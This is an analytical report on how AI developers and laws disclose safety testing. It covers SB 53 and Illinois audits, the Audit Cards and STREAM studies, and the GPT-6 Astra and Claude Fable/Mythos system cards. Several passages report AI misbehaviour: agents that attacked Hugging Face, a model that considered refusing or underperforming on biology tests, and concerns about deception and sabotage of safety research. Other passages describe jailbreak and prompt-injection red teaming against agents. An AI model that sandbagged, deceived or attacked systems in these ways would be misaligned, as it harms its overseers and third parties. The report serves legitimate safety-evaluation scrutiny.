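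From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

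The auditor under the Illinois Act checks whether the company complied with the section on frameworks, reports and redactions, and does not have to test a model. The audit could still catch a developer that promised outside red teaming in its framework and never arranged it, because the same section requires a developer to follow its framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* goes further than the statute in describing these as safety audits of frontier models.

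The audit report must list the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, the method, and the kind of information they reviewed. These entries correspond closely to the categories of testers, access and methods. Illinois thus requires more detail about auditors than about red-teamers.

### The texts against the seven fields

The three state laws require nearly the same things, so the table uses one column for each of their two documents. The NIST column lists only the main points of NIST's advice.

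| Field | State transparency report (binding) | State framework (binding, general to all models) | NIST advice (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | How far third-party evaluators took part | How the company uses third parties | Testers' expertise affects the quality of results (AI 600-1) |
| Access | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | – |
| Methods | Summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments | How the company sets and assesses thresholds | Ways of measuring misuse risk (AI 800-1 draft) |
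| Findings | Summary of the results of those assessments | Nothing specific | Share results with those who approve release (AI 600-1) |
| Severity | Nothing for individual findings | Capability thresholds, possibly in tiers | – |
| Mitigations and residual risk | Other steps under the framework; nothing specific on the risk that remains | How the company applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate | Regular reports on managing misuse risk (AI 800-1 draft) |
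| Not tested | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | – |

Only one entry, "How far third-party evaluators took part", concerns the testers themselves. A developer could plausibly satisfy it by naming two organisations, without saying how long they worked, who paid them or whether the filters were on.

### Complaints and enforcement under SB 53

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.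 It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model.

The complaint depended on comparing OpenAI's framework with its report. SB 53 makes that kind of check possible because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. But outsiders can only hold a company to what it has promised, so it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague framework. The ban on misleading statements only partly offsets this.

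No public enforcement action over a published report seems to have followed by December 2026. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". His office may be looking into the complaint privately.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules also did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain why the rules did not apply. It covers death or bodily injury after someone takes a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a model deceiving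 its own developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company, with no injuries and damage well short of $1 billion, does not obviously fit any of these.

In August, OpenAI called for the law to go further, a year after lobbying against it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hinder its competitors.

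## Two studies that checked published reports against a list of fields

Neither the EU nor the three US states require developers to publish much about who tested a model or what the testers could access. Some developers publish these details anyway, and two groups of researchers have measured how often. Each group listed what a report should contain and checked published reports against its list. One list covers the circumstances of any kind of test, and its creators applied it to 20 reports. The other is much more detailed but covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and researchers have applied it to three system cards.

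### How the Audit Cards template works

*Audit Cards*, by Leon Staufer, Mick Yang, Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper, uses the word "audit" for any formal evaluation of an AI model, including red teaming, benchmarks and uplift studies, which are experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task. The researchers read 25 papers about evaluating AI systems and scored how strongly each one recommended reporting a given kind of information. A paper got 2 points if the recommendation was central to its argument, 1 if it was minor and 0 if it was absent. The researchers used the results to write a template, which they refined after interviewing ten experts.

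Three of the template's nine components apply to the whole report: the reasons for the testers' choices, the assumptions behind the test (for example, that a good score on written questions predicts skill in a laboratory), and the limitations of the findings.

The other six describe the particular test:

- "Who" means the testers' expertise and background.
- "What" means the scope and purpose of the test, and the conditions under which its results will expire.
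- "How" means the procedure and how to interpret the scores.
- "Access" means what the testers could reach, with or without safeguards, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- "Integrity" means how the testers got the job and who paid them.
- "Review" means independent checks on the work and a way for readers to send corrections.

The template has no component for the severity of individual findings or for the fixes that followed, so the scores can't show how often reports include either.

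### What the 20 reports contained

The researchers chose 20 reports on leading AI systems, dated between October 2023 and February 2025. Thirteen came from developers, including the system cards for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3. The other seven came from outside evaluators: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

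Each report got 2 points for each component it covered comprehensively, 1 for each it covered minimally and 0 for each it left out. The researchers scored how fully a report described a test, not how good the test was. A report that said nobody had reviewed the work and explained why would have earned the full 2 points for review.

The average across all components was 0.86, slightly below "minimal". Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30), scope (1.25) and method (1.15), and lower on the testers' identity (0.75). Twelve of the 20 described the testers' expertise, but only three described the testers' background, such as their record of running evaluations.

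The average score for access was 0.35. Seven reports gave some information about the testers' level of access, time or computing power, but none gave enough for full marks. The other 13 gave no information about any of these.

Integrity had the lowest average score, 0.15. Only three reports scored above zero, and their disclosures tended to be about people hired to provide a human comparison for the model, not the testers. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its results out of date, such as further training, even though developers often update a model after publishing its system card.

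Outside evaluators did only a little better than developers, with the scores in the study's table averaging 0.97 for their seven reports and 0.80 for the developers' 13. All seven outside reports scored zero on integrity, which is a serious gap because readers rely on outside evaluators for their independence and can't judge that independence without knowing who chose the evaluators and on what terms. Funding is fairly obvious for a government institute but may not be for a private organisation.

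Scores also varied a lot between reports from the same company. Google DeepMind's card for Gemma 2 scored 0.56, while its paper on Gemini 1.5, also dated December 2024, scored 1.44, the highest in the study. The company evidently knew how to write a detailed report, so lack of knowledge can't explain the Gemma 2 card's low score.

### Requests and reports compared

The same researchers also read 21 governance frameworks and gave each one a point for every component it required or recommended reporting. Six were national or EU rules and proposals, nine were other norms such as declarations from international AI summits, and six were safety policies of AI companies.

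The table shows the results alongside the reports' average scores. The first column of numbers gives how many of the 25 papers recommended reporting each component, as either a central or a minor point.

| Component | Papers (of 25) | Frameworks (of 21) | Average in reports (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 14 | 11 | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | 23 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Limitations | 14 | 10 | 1.30 |
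| Who | 18 | 11 | 0.75 |
| What | 20 | 15 | 1.25 |
| How | 19 | 13 | 1.15 |
| Access | 12 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 11 | 8 | 0.15 |
| Review | 17 | 16 | 1.10 |

(The paper prints an average of 0.56 for assumptions, but the scores in its own table average 0.60.)

Access, assumptions and integrity come last in both of the right-hand columns, but the table can't establish that developers leave them out because nobody asks for them.

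Most of the pattern comes from those three components. Across all nine, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.6, where 1 would mean that both rank the components in the same order. Without those three, it is about −0.2, which amounts to no relationship with only six components left. Limitations, for example, score highest in the reports, but fewer than half of the frameworks ask for them.

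Only two frameworks asked for information about access. One was the International AI Safety Report, which is non-binding advice. The other was the EU's, which the researchers read together with the draft Code of March 2025. Timing is another problem here, because that draft came out a month after the last of the 20 reports. Four documents, two from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, still gave some information about access, although neither company's own policy asked for it.

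Companies' reporting practices could also influence the frameworks. Six of the 21 frameworks are company policies, and a company may promise to report only what it already reports or is comfortable reporting. The version of Google's policy that the researchers cite dates from February 2025, after all four of Google's documents in the sample.

Lawmakers and report writers may also have overlooked the same things that specialists did, since access and integrity are the two components that the fewest papers recommended reporting. This doesn't explain the results for assumptions, which 23 of the 25 papers recommended reporting, a recommendation few others followed.

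A better test would score the same companies' reports before and after a rule requires a particular field. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, so researchers could now compare their 2025 and 2026 cards on that point. The EU's Code is less useful for this because most of what it requires goes to the AI Office in confidence.

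The scoring is also coarse, as the researchers acknowledge. A report could score 1 for access by mentioning "early access" in passing, or by giving the dates, model version and active filters but not the computing budget. The overall averages leave out more detail because they weight every component equally. Apollo Research's report had one of the better averages, 1.22, despite scoring zero on the who, access and integrity components. Developers have since replaced the models described in all 20 reports, so the study is best read as a record of practice up to early 2025.

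### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, asked for much more detail on a narrower subject. Their checklist has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They refined it with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

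| Group | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test relates to; the scores that would show a dangerous ability is present or absent; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested; the safeguards running; how testers tried to bring out the model's full ability |
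| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; the margin of error; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why there was no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; the evidence that would have changed it; expected progress in the next few months; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

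No test has to meet all 28 criteria. Some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones, and tests with and without a human baseline have separate criteria. A test with one kind of grader and a human baseline has to meet 23.

For each criterion, a report gets half a point if it meets the minimum and a full point if it also includes all or most of the remaining details. On elicitation, for example, a report gets half a point if it describes how the testers prompted the model and what tools they gave it. For a full point, it also has to explain how they designed the prompts and state the limits on computing time. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report adequate for outside scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

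The scores reflect only information in the report itself, so a developer can't rely on a benchmark's original paper to supply the human baseline. A developer may withhold sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards, partly because the version with safeguards can score higher. This happened in two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's o1 system card. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model not to refuse may also make it less capable, in which case tests of this "helpful-only" version would understate the danger.

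### Three system cards against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, applied it to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these because the cards were among the most detailed available. Other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to compare.

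For most tests, two of the three markers marked the card separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one person did the first marking. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing. The markers had an interest in showing that their own checklist was useful, but they published their reasons for each mark, so others can check them.

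They scored each test in a card separately. The table gives the scores they highlighted, which include both fully and partially satisfied criteria.

| System card | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 |
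| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Even the best-reported tests left out about half of the applicable items. Developers could improve a good deal by copying each other, since 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison received partial or full marks on at least one card, and eight of those received full marks. All three cards used versions of the same benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind gave a margin of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

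None of the three cards even partially satisfied any of the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these gaps: example questions, a full account of elicitation, and the evidence that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. For the last, STREAM's sample text describes a developer that lists five conditions before testing and agrees to raise the model's risk level if any three hold. One condition is a red team getting past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. Without a statement like this, readers can't tell whether any result would have made the developer more cautious.

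### How missing details changed the results

Reed and colleagues also worked through cases in which a missing detail made a result hard to interpret or gave the wrong impression.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models on six tests. The chart showed steady improvement, but readers could learn little from it about how dangerous the model was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the new model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts' virology scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison somewhat favors the model.

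OpenAI's card gave o3 and the older o1 the same score on the virology test, 59%. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the benchmark, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task, when it may only have reached the ceiling of the easier test. SecureBio published its recommendation after the card came out. But the card did not discuss how the easier format might affect the result, although it clearly explained how OpenAI had changed the format of ProtocolQA.

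Anthropic's card reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example. The same score would mean very different things depending on whether the questions required a model to recall textbook facts or to plan several difficult steps.

All of this concerns benchmarks, because STREAM's first version excludes red teaming and uplift studies. Some of its criteria, such as those on the version tested, active safeguards and elicitation, apply easily to red teaming. Others, such as those on the number of questions or the answer key, make little sense when testers invent attacks as they go. Developers may describe their red teaming less fully than their benchmarks, which are easier to write up. Reed and colleagues warn that three cards from one season may not represent the industry, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

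### What the industry considers safe to publish

Some of the missing details could help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests by how widely developers can share it. It covers red teaming, uplift studies and benchmarks, and draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

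The first tier is for the public. It includes:

- the research question and the general method
- one example question, with dangerous details removed
- the models tested
- the participants' expertise in biology and experience with the model
- the main findings, including general risk levels with and without mitigations
- the study's limitations

The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. It includes full descriptions of who might attack and how, detailed methods, and the elicitation techniques testers used. The third tier is private and covers specific weaknesses in a model, its training data and private sets of test questions. A developer can share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

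By this standard too, the three system cards should have included example questions, at least for their less sensitive tests. It is less clear whether developers should publish details of their elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted them to, but there was no consensus. The Forum suggests that developers could publish the number of hours spent on elicitation, or the general kind of tools used, and share the rest privately. This is a reasonable compromise, and it would give readers far more information than a statement that testers tried hard.

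None of the tiers mentions who paid the testers or how the developer chose them. The Forum has therefore not classed integrity, the lowest-scoring component in *Audit Cards*, as dangerous to publish.

The tier can depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, developers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. Withholding details of the danger makes sense, but this approach would leave the public with the least information about the most dangerous models, for which the quality of the safeguards matters most.

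### Wider surveys with less detail

Marking reports by hand is slow, and later researchers have used software to cover many more models. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Their scale has 23 subsections, and safety evaluation and critical risk together make up 45% of the score. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Developers lost the most points for missing information on deceptive behaviour, false statements and child safety.

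A score of 80% is much higher than the 11 out of 23 that Claude Opus 4's best-reported test achieved under STREAM, but the models and the lists differ. A broad list covering a developer's whole documentation is probably easier to satisfy than a detailed one about a single test. Comparing documents is also laborious because their section names vary. Across five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, and information about usage appeared under 97 of them.

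*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey so far, with a database of about 102,000 published benchmark results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Anka Reuel also worked on *Audit Cards*. In the database, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

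Some of these gaps may be in the database and not in the original reports. Ghosh and colleagues checked each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 items, and the median benchmark had three (10.7%). But they drew much of this information from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The other 424 would score poorly even if they were well documented elsewhere. The missing test settings are better evidence of a real problem, although settings that a developer gave in a paragraph of a system card might still be counted as missing.

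The survey also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one organisation. In 94 (52%) of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported results on the same measure, the results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Two red teams' success rates would probably differ by more, because the teams don't start from the same questions.

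## How OpenAI's system cards describe the testers

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It describes their work in its system cards, so readers can compare its disclosures about testers over several years. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gives more detail about what testers could access than most of the reports scored in *Audit Cards* did, but it omits the number of people who tested the model.

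### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI recruited 41 outsiders to test GPT-4. According to Ahmad and colleagues' 2024 paper on the company's external red teaming, OpenAI looked for people who knew about the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the risk of a model acting on its own or seeking power. It needed a different team for the image generator DALL-E 3 because it was more interested in misleading pictures and in how the model portrayed different groups of people.

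According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers examined the model, which accepts text, sound, images and video and can reply in speech. In the last phase, they used it through the voice mode of OpenAI's iPhone app, much as a customer would. OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks, and attack the safeguards as its staff improved them.

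The testers found that the model sometimes imitated the voice of the person talking to it, and OpenAI then built safeguards and automated tests for this. Ahmad and colleagues also report that OpenAI used the range of voices and accents in the red-team recordings to check whether the model worked equally well for different speakers. A team of the same size with only one accent would have been much less useful for this check, a difference that the headcount of "more than 100" doesn't show.

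### The outside testers of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Relatively few people could judge how dangerous a skilled attacker would be with its help, so the testers' expertise matters more than it did for GPT-4o. Ahmad and colleagues had warned that, as models became more capable, testers would need more knowledge to judge their outputs and more effort to break their safeguards.

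The table lists the private and non-profit organisations that tested Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested it.

| Outside group | What OpenAI counts | Version and safeguards | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, which develops automated attacks on AI systems | 1,810 attacks hidden in material the model reads | A version with safeguards on | Not given |
| SecureBio | Scores on tests of biological ability and of refusals | For ability, pre-release and helpful-only versions with the production filters off; for refusals, a safeguarded version | Not given |
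| Irregular, an AI security company | 258 hacking challenges in three sets | Not given | Not given |
| Apollo Research | Six test environments, with 10,000 runs in one comparison | A near-final version, with its written reasoning visible for two days | Three days |
| Private red-teaming organisations, unnamed | Four organisations | The model behind its safeguards, with feedback on what blocked each attack | Not given |

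None of these numbers is a count of people. Four organisations could mean four freelancers or several hundred staff. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from contests it ran in early 2026, and the card doesn't give the number of people who wrote them.

Apollo is the only group whose testing time is given in days. It had three days, and it cited the limited time as one reason not to read much into the low rates of misbehaviour it found. There is no figure for the other groups, so readers can't tell whether they had longer.

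The entries on the model version are better. OpenAI explains that SecureBio measured ability with the filters off and refusals with safeguards in place, so a reader knows which results describe the model and which describe something closer to the product. But OpenAI doesn't identify the version or the safeguards in its account of Irregular's tests. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If some of Astra's failures were refusals, that score would understate its ability.

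### Jailbreak tests by four unnamed organisations

OpenAI describes the four unnamed organisations as experienced in testing its models and safeguards. They combined human skill with automated methods. A special interface gave them what OpenAI calls "grey-box" access, which let them see at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attack. Charnock and colleagues use the term differently. The organisations submitted records of their attacks so that OpenAI could reproduce and fix the problems.

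None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI first checked how much forbidden help an attack unlocked and, if it unlocked any, how much of the model's skill remained. For cybersecurity, it measured skill with ExploitBench, a set of tests in which the model turns known flaws in a browser's code engine into working attacks. This is a sensible way to grade, because an attack that gets Astra to comply but leaves it unable to write working code is less serious than one that leaves its ability intact.

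OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added safeguards against them. Its internal testers could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and OpenAI's safeguard policies, which the outside organisations apparently could not. That may be why the two groups got different results. But the outside testers may also have had less time, started after the fixes, or found similar weaknesses that didn't meet the severity criteria. Knowing when they tested and for how long would help to separate these explanations.

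The card doesn't give the number of testers or the time they spent, so "none found" is weak evidence of safety. It would be fairly reassuring if a dozen specialists had spent three months failing to break the safeguards, but it would show little if each organisation had assigned one person for a week.

### Hours that are not tester hours

OpenAI gives a much larger number for its automated red teaming. It estimates that one measured part took 200,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, the same as running 1,000 of those chips for a little over eight days. The estimate covers only the computing Astra used to respond, not the computing used by the programs attacking it, so the total was larger. The figure is useful evidence of scale, but it doesn't show how varied the attacks were, because a program repeating variations on a few ideas could use as many GPU-hours as one trying thousands of different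 ideas.

The card also gives the model's working hours for a test in which Astra attacked a web browser and an operating system. Astra took 29 hours to break into the browser, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, which had more protections. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but the test's rules barred them from giving Astra ideas. The card doesn't give the number of experts.

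On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra and handle tasks such as email. In one automated test, the agents received 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. In another, a program kept revising its emails in response to the agents' behaviour but failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

The human testers had more success. They posed as colleagues or online services and tried to steal data or take control of the agents. Most attempts failed, but early testing exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI then tightened its rules and retested some of the scenarios. The automated tests may have come after those changes, so the two sets of results can't be fairly compared. The appendix gives exact totals for the automated attacks, which found nothing, but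 describes the human testers only as "highly technical" members of internal and external teams.

### People who did not attack the model

OpenAI describes people in other roles much better. To measure how well experts answer laboratory questions, it recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience for one test, and 12 independent experts with PhDs for another. It surveyed 14 outside experts about the scores that should cause alarm, and invited 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop on future risks.

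*Audit Cards* found a similar imbalance in older reports. One likely reason is that researchers are used to describing study participants, and they see the people in a human baseline that way and red-teamers more as contractors. But a red-team result depends on the people involved at least as much as a baseline does.

An appendix on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, describes no outside testing. OpenAI rated both below Critical for cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as the previous generation, so it may have considered the earlier tests sufficient, but the appendix doesn't discuss this. In November, OpenAI began offering a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026).

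### How OpenAI chooses testers and access

OpenAI says it considers the missing details. As Ahmad and colleagues describe the process, staff first decide which risks to investigate, based on early test results, past problems and the ways people are likely to use the model. Ideally, they write a question for each risk that covers what could go wrong, who could suffer, and who or what could cause it. Outside testers can then narrow or widen the list. These testers may be individual experts, academic groups, specialist firms or entrants in public contests. OpenAI may use its own staff instead where legal or intellectual-property concerns make outside testing impractical.

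The company also chooses among four stages of access:

- **Before any safeguards.** Testers can see early signs of what the model can do, but the model may be awkward to use and will differ from the released version.
- **With some safeguards.** Testers can check whether the model refuses harmful requests, while OpenAI still has time to improve its other protections.
- **With safeguards on the model and the surrounding system.** This is closer to the product, but may lack measures such as monitoring users and enforcing the rules against them.
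- **After release.** Testers face every protection that a customer would, but customers may already have found the same problems.

The four organisations that tried to jailbreak Astra probably worked at the third stage. SecureBio worked at more than one stage, since it had a helpful-only version as well as safeguarded ones. The card therefore describes OpenAI's choices about access fairly well but mostly leaves out its choices about people, as the table shows.

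| Detail | The 2024 paper | The Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | No target | Number of organisations only |
| Countries and languages | Among the characteristics to consider when forming a team, along with age, gender and education | Nothing |
| Expertise | Matched to the risks under test | The field of each named organisation; for the other four, experience with OpenAI's models |
| Selection | Staff set the first priorities and outsiders refine them | "Longstanding relationships" with the four; no reasons for choosing the named organisations |
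| Pay | Fair compensation | Nothing |
| Hours | No target | Three days for Apollo |

Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay mainly for the testers' sake, together with mental health support and informed consent, because the work can involve disturbing material. How testers are paid also affects how to interpret the results. A bonus for each successful attack gives them a reason to submit many easy ones, whereas an hourly rate lets them spend a week on a difficult attack that may fail.

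The four organisations had worked on earlier launches, so they already knew the safeguards and could refine old attacks. But a firm that hopes to be invited to the next launch might hesitate to embarrass its client. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that early access may give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. Because the four firms are unnamed, readers can't judge how much any of this applies to them.

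OpenAI has begun to address conflicts of interest in a separate programme, whose rules cover disclosing them and publishing results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to assess its models and safeguards on its premises. Extending the disclosure rules to the firms that test for jailbreaks would fill part of the gap.

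### Why a headcount is not enough

Restoring the headcount would help only a little, because it doesn't show how many hours the testers worked. Ten specialists who each work five hours a week for eight weeks put in 400 hours, the same total as 400 people working one hour each. If the specialists worked full time, at 40 hours a week, they would put in 3,200 hours, yet a card could truthfully describe either schedule as "10 specialists for two months".

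The two groups can also do different testing in the same 400 hours. If each person needs half an hour to read the instructions and learn the interface, the large group uses 200 hours before testing starts and the specialists use five. Nobody in the large group would have time to develop an attack that takes ten hours, but each specialist could try three.

The large group would be better at finding other problems. Its 400 people might speak 30 languages, and one of them could discover within minutes that the model gives dangerous advice in Swahili, which ten specialists working only in English would miss. A developer worried that its model might help with cyberattacks should probably hire the specialists, while one launching a voice assistant worldwide may need the large group.

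A card should give the number of testers, the hours they worked, and how they divided that time between risk areas. It should list attack attempts separately, because an automated tool can make thousands in the time a person takes to make ten.

### Privacy and totals

Developers have good reasons not to name individual testers. Testers have an ordinary interest in privacy, and some might face harassment or pressure. People who want to get past a model's safeguards could seek out a biologist known for having done it. A firm that holds records of attacks that still work on OpenAI's models is also a tempting target for thieves. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent a developer from naming its contractors.

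None of these reasons prevents a developer from giving totals. To take an invented example, OpenAI could write that the four organisations supplied 30 people, 18 for computer security and 12 for biology, that a typical tester spent 25 hours, and that OpenAI paid them by the hour. OpenAI already describes its 19 laboratory scientists in this way without naming them, and the Frontier Model Forum puts participants' expertise in the tier of information suitable for the public.

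Totals can still identify people in a small team. If a card lists one virologist from Iceland, colleagues will guess who it is. The developer could merge categories until each contains at least five people, and give continents instead of countries. Readers would lose some detail but still learn whether any biologists took part and whether anybody tested outside North America and Europe.

The case for withholding organisations' names is weaker, since OpenAI names several others in the same card. If the four unnamed organisations need anonymity for security, OpenAI could still state whether any of them gets a large share of its income from OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements are a poor reason for omitting totals, because OpenAI could include permission to publish them in its next contracts.

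## How Anthropic's system cards report results before and after safeguards

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra identifies most of the model versions that outside groups tested. Anthropic's cards make the difference between versions easier to see because the company now releases some models in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June, covers one underlying model. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a few trusted partners can use it.

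To judge how dangerous Fable 5 is, a reader needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, what the safeguards are, what the model can do with them in place, whether it crossed a danger threshold, and how much risk remains. On biological weapons, Anthropic gives plenty of detail about the model without safeguards but no comparable results for the model with them.

### Biology tests with the safeguards off

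Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on catastrophic risk, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the few world-leading specialists whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new types, so that a well-funded team could complete the whole project without recruiting one.

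For red teaming, uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests, Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5. For the automated CB-2 tests and a team exercise, it used the final version, because the model was unlikely to refuse those tasks. Anthropic didn't compare the two versions directly but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. On a small fraction of tasks, the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

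The table shows the scores that Anthropic would consider notable on each automated test, and how the model did.

| Test | Threshold | Notable score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Long virology task 2 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that passes gene companies' safety screening | CB-1 | All 10 target pathogens for "low concern" | 2 of 10 |
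| Predicting the properties of RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above the 90th percentile |
| Designing new RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of the same people | Above the 75th percentile |
| Predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Score of a standard protein model | Above that score |

Anthropic considers an exercise on a beneficial problem, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus, to be its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models, and each pair had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three beat all of them on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

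Anthropic concluded that access to the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every pair had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how large that advantage would have been without it. Six pairs are also too few to rule out a modest remaining advantage, since one or two strong generalists could have produced the same ranking.

The result was weaker in the trial closest to the real danger, in which five three-person teams used the helpful-only model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but all five plans had critical gaps.

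### The safeguards and the missing second result

Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor requests and block dangerous ones. Anthropic used classifiers against biological weapons on earlier models, and for Fable 5 it added broader ones that restrict advanced biology research. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. In the main interface for software developers, the request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback.

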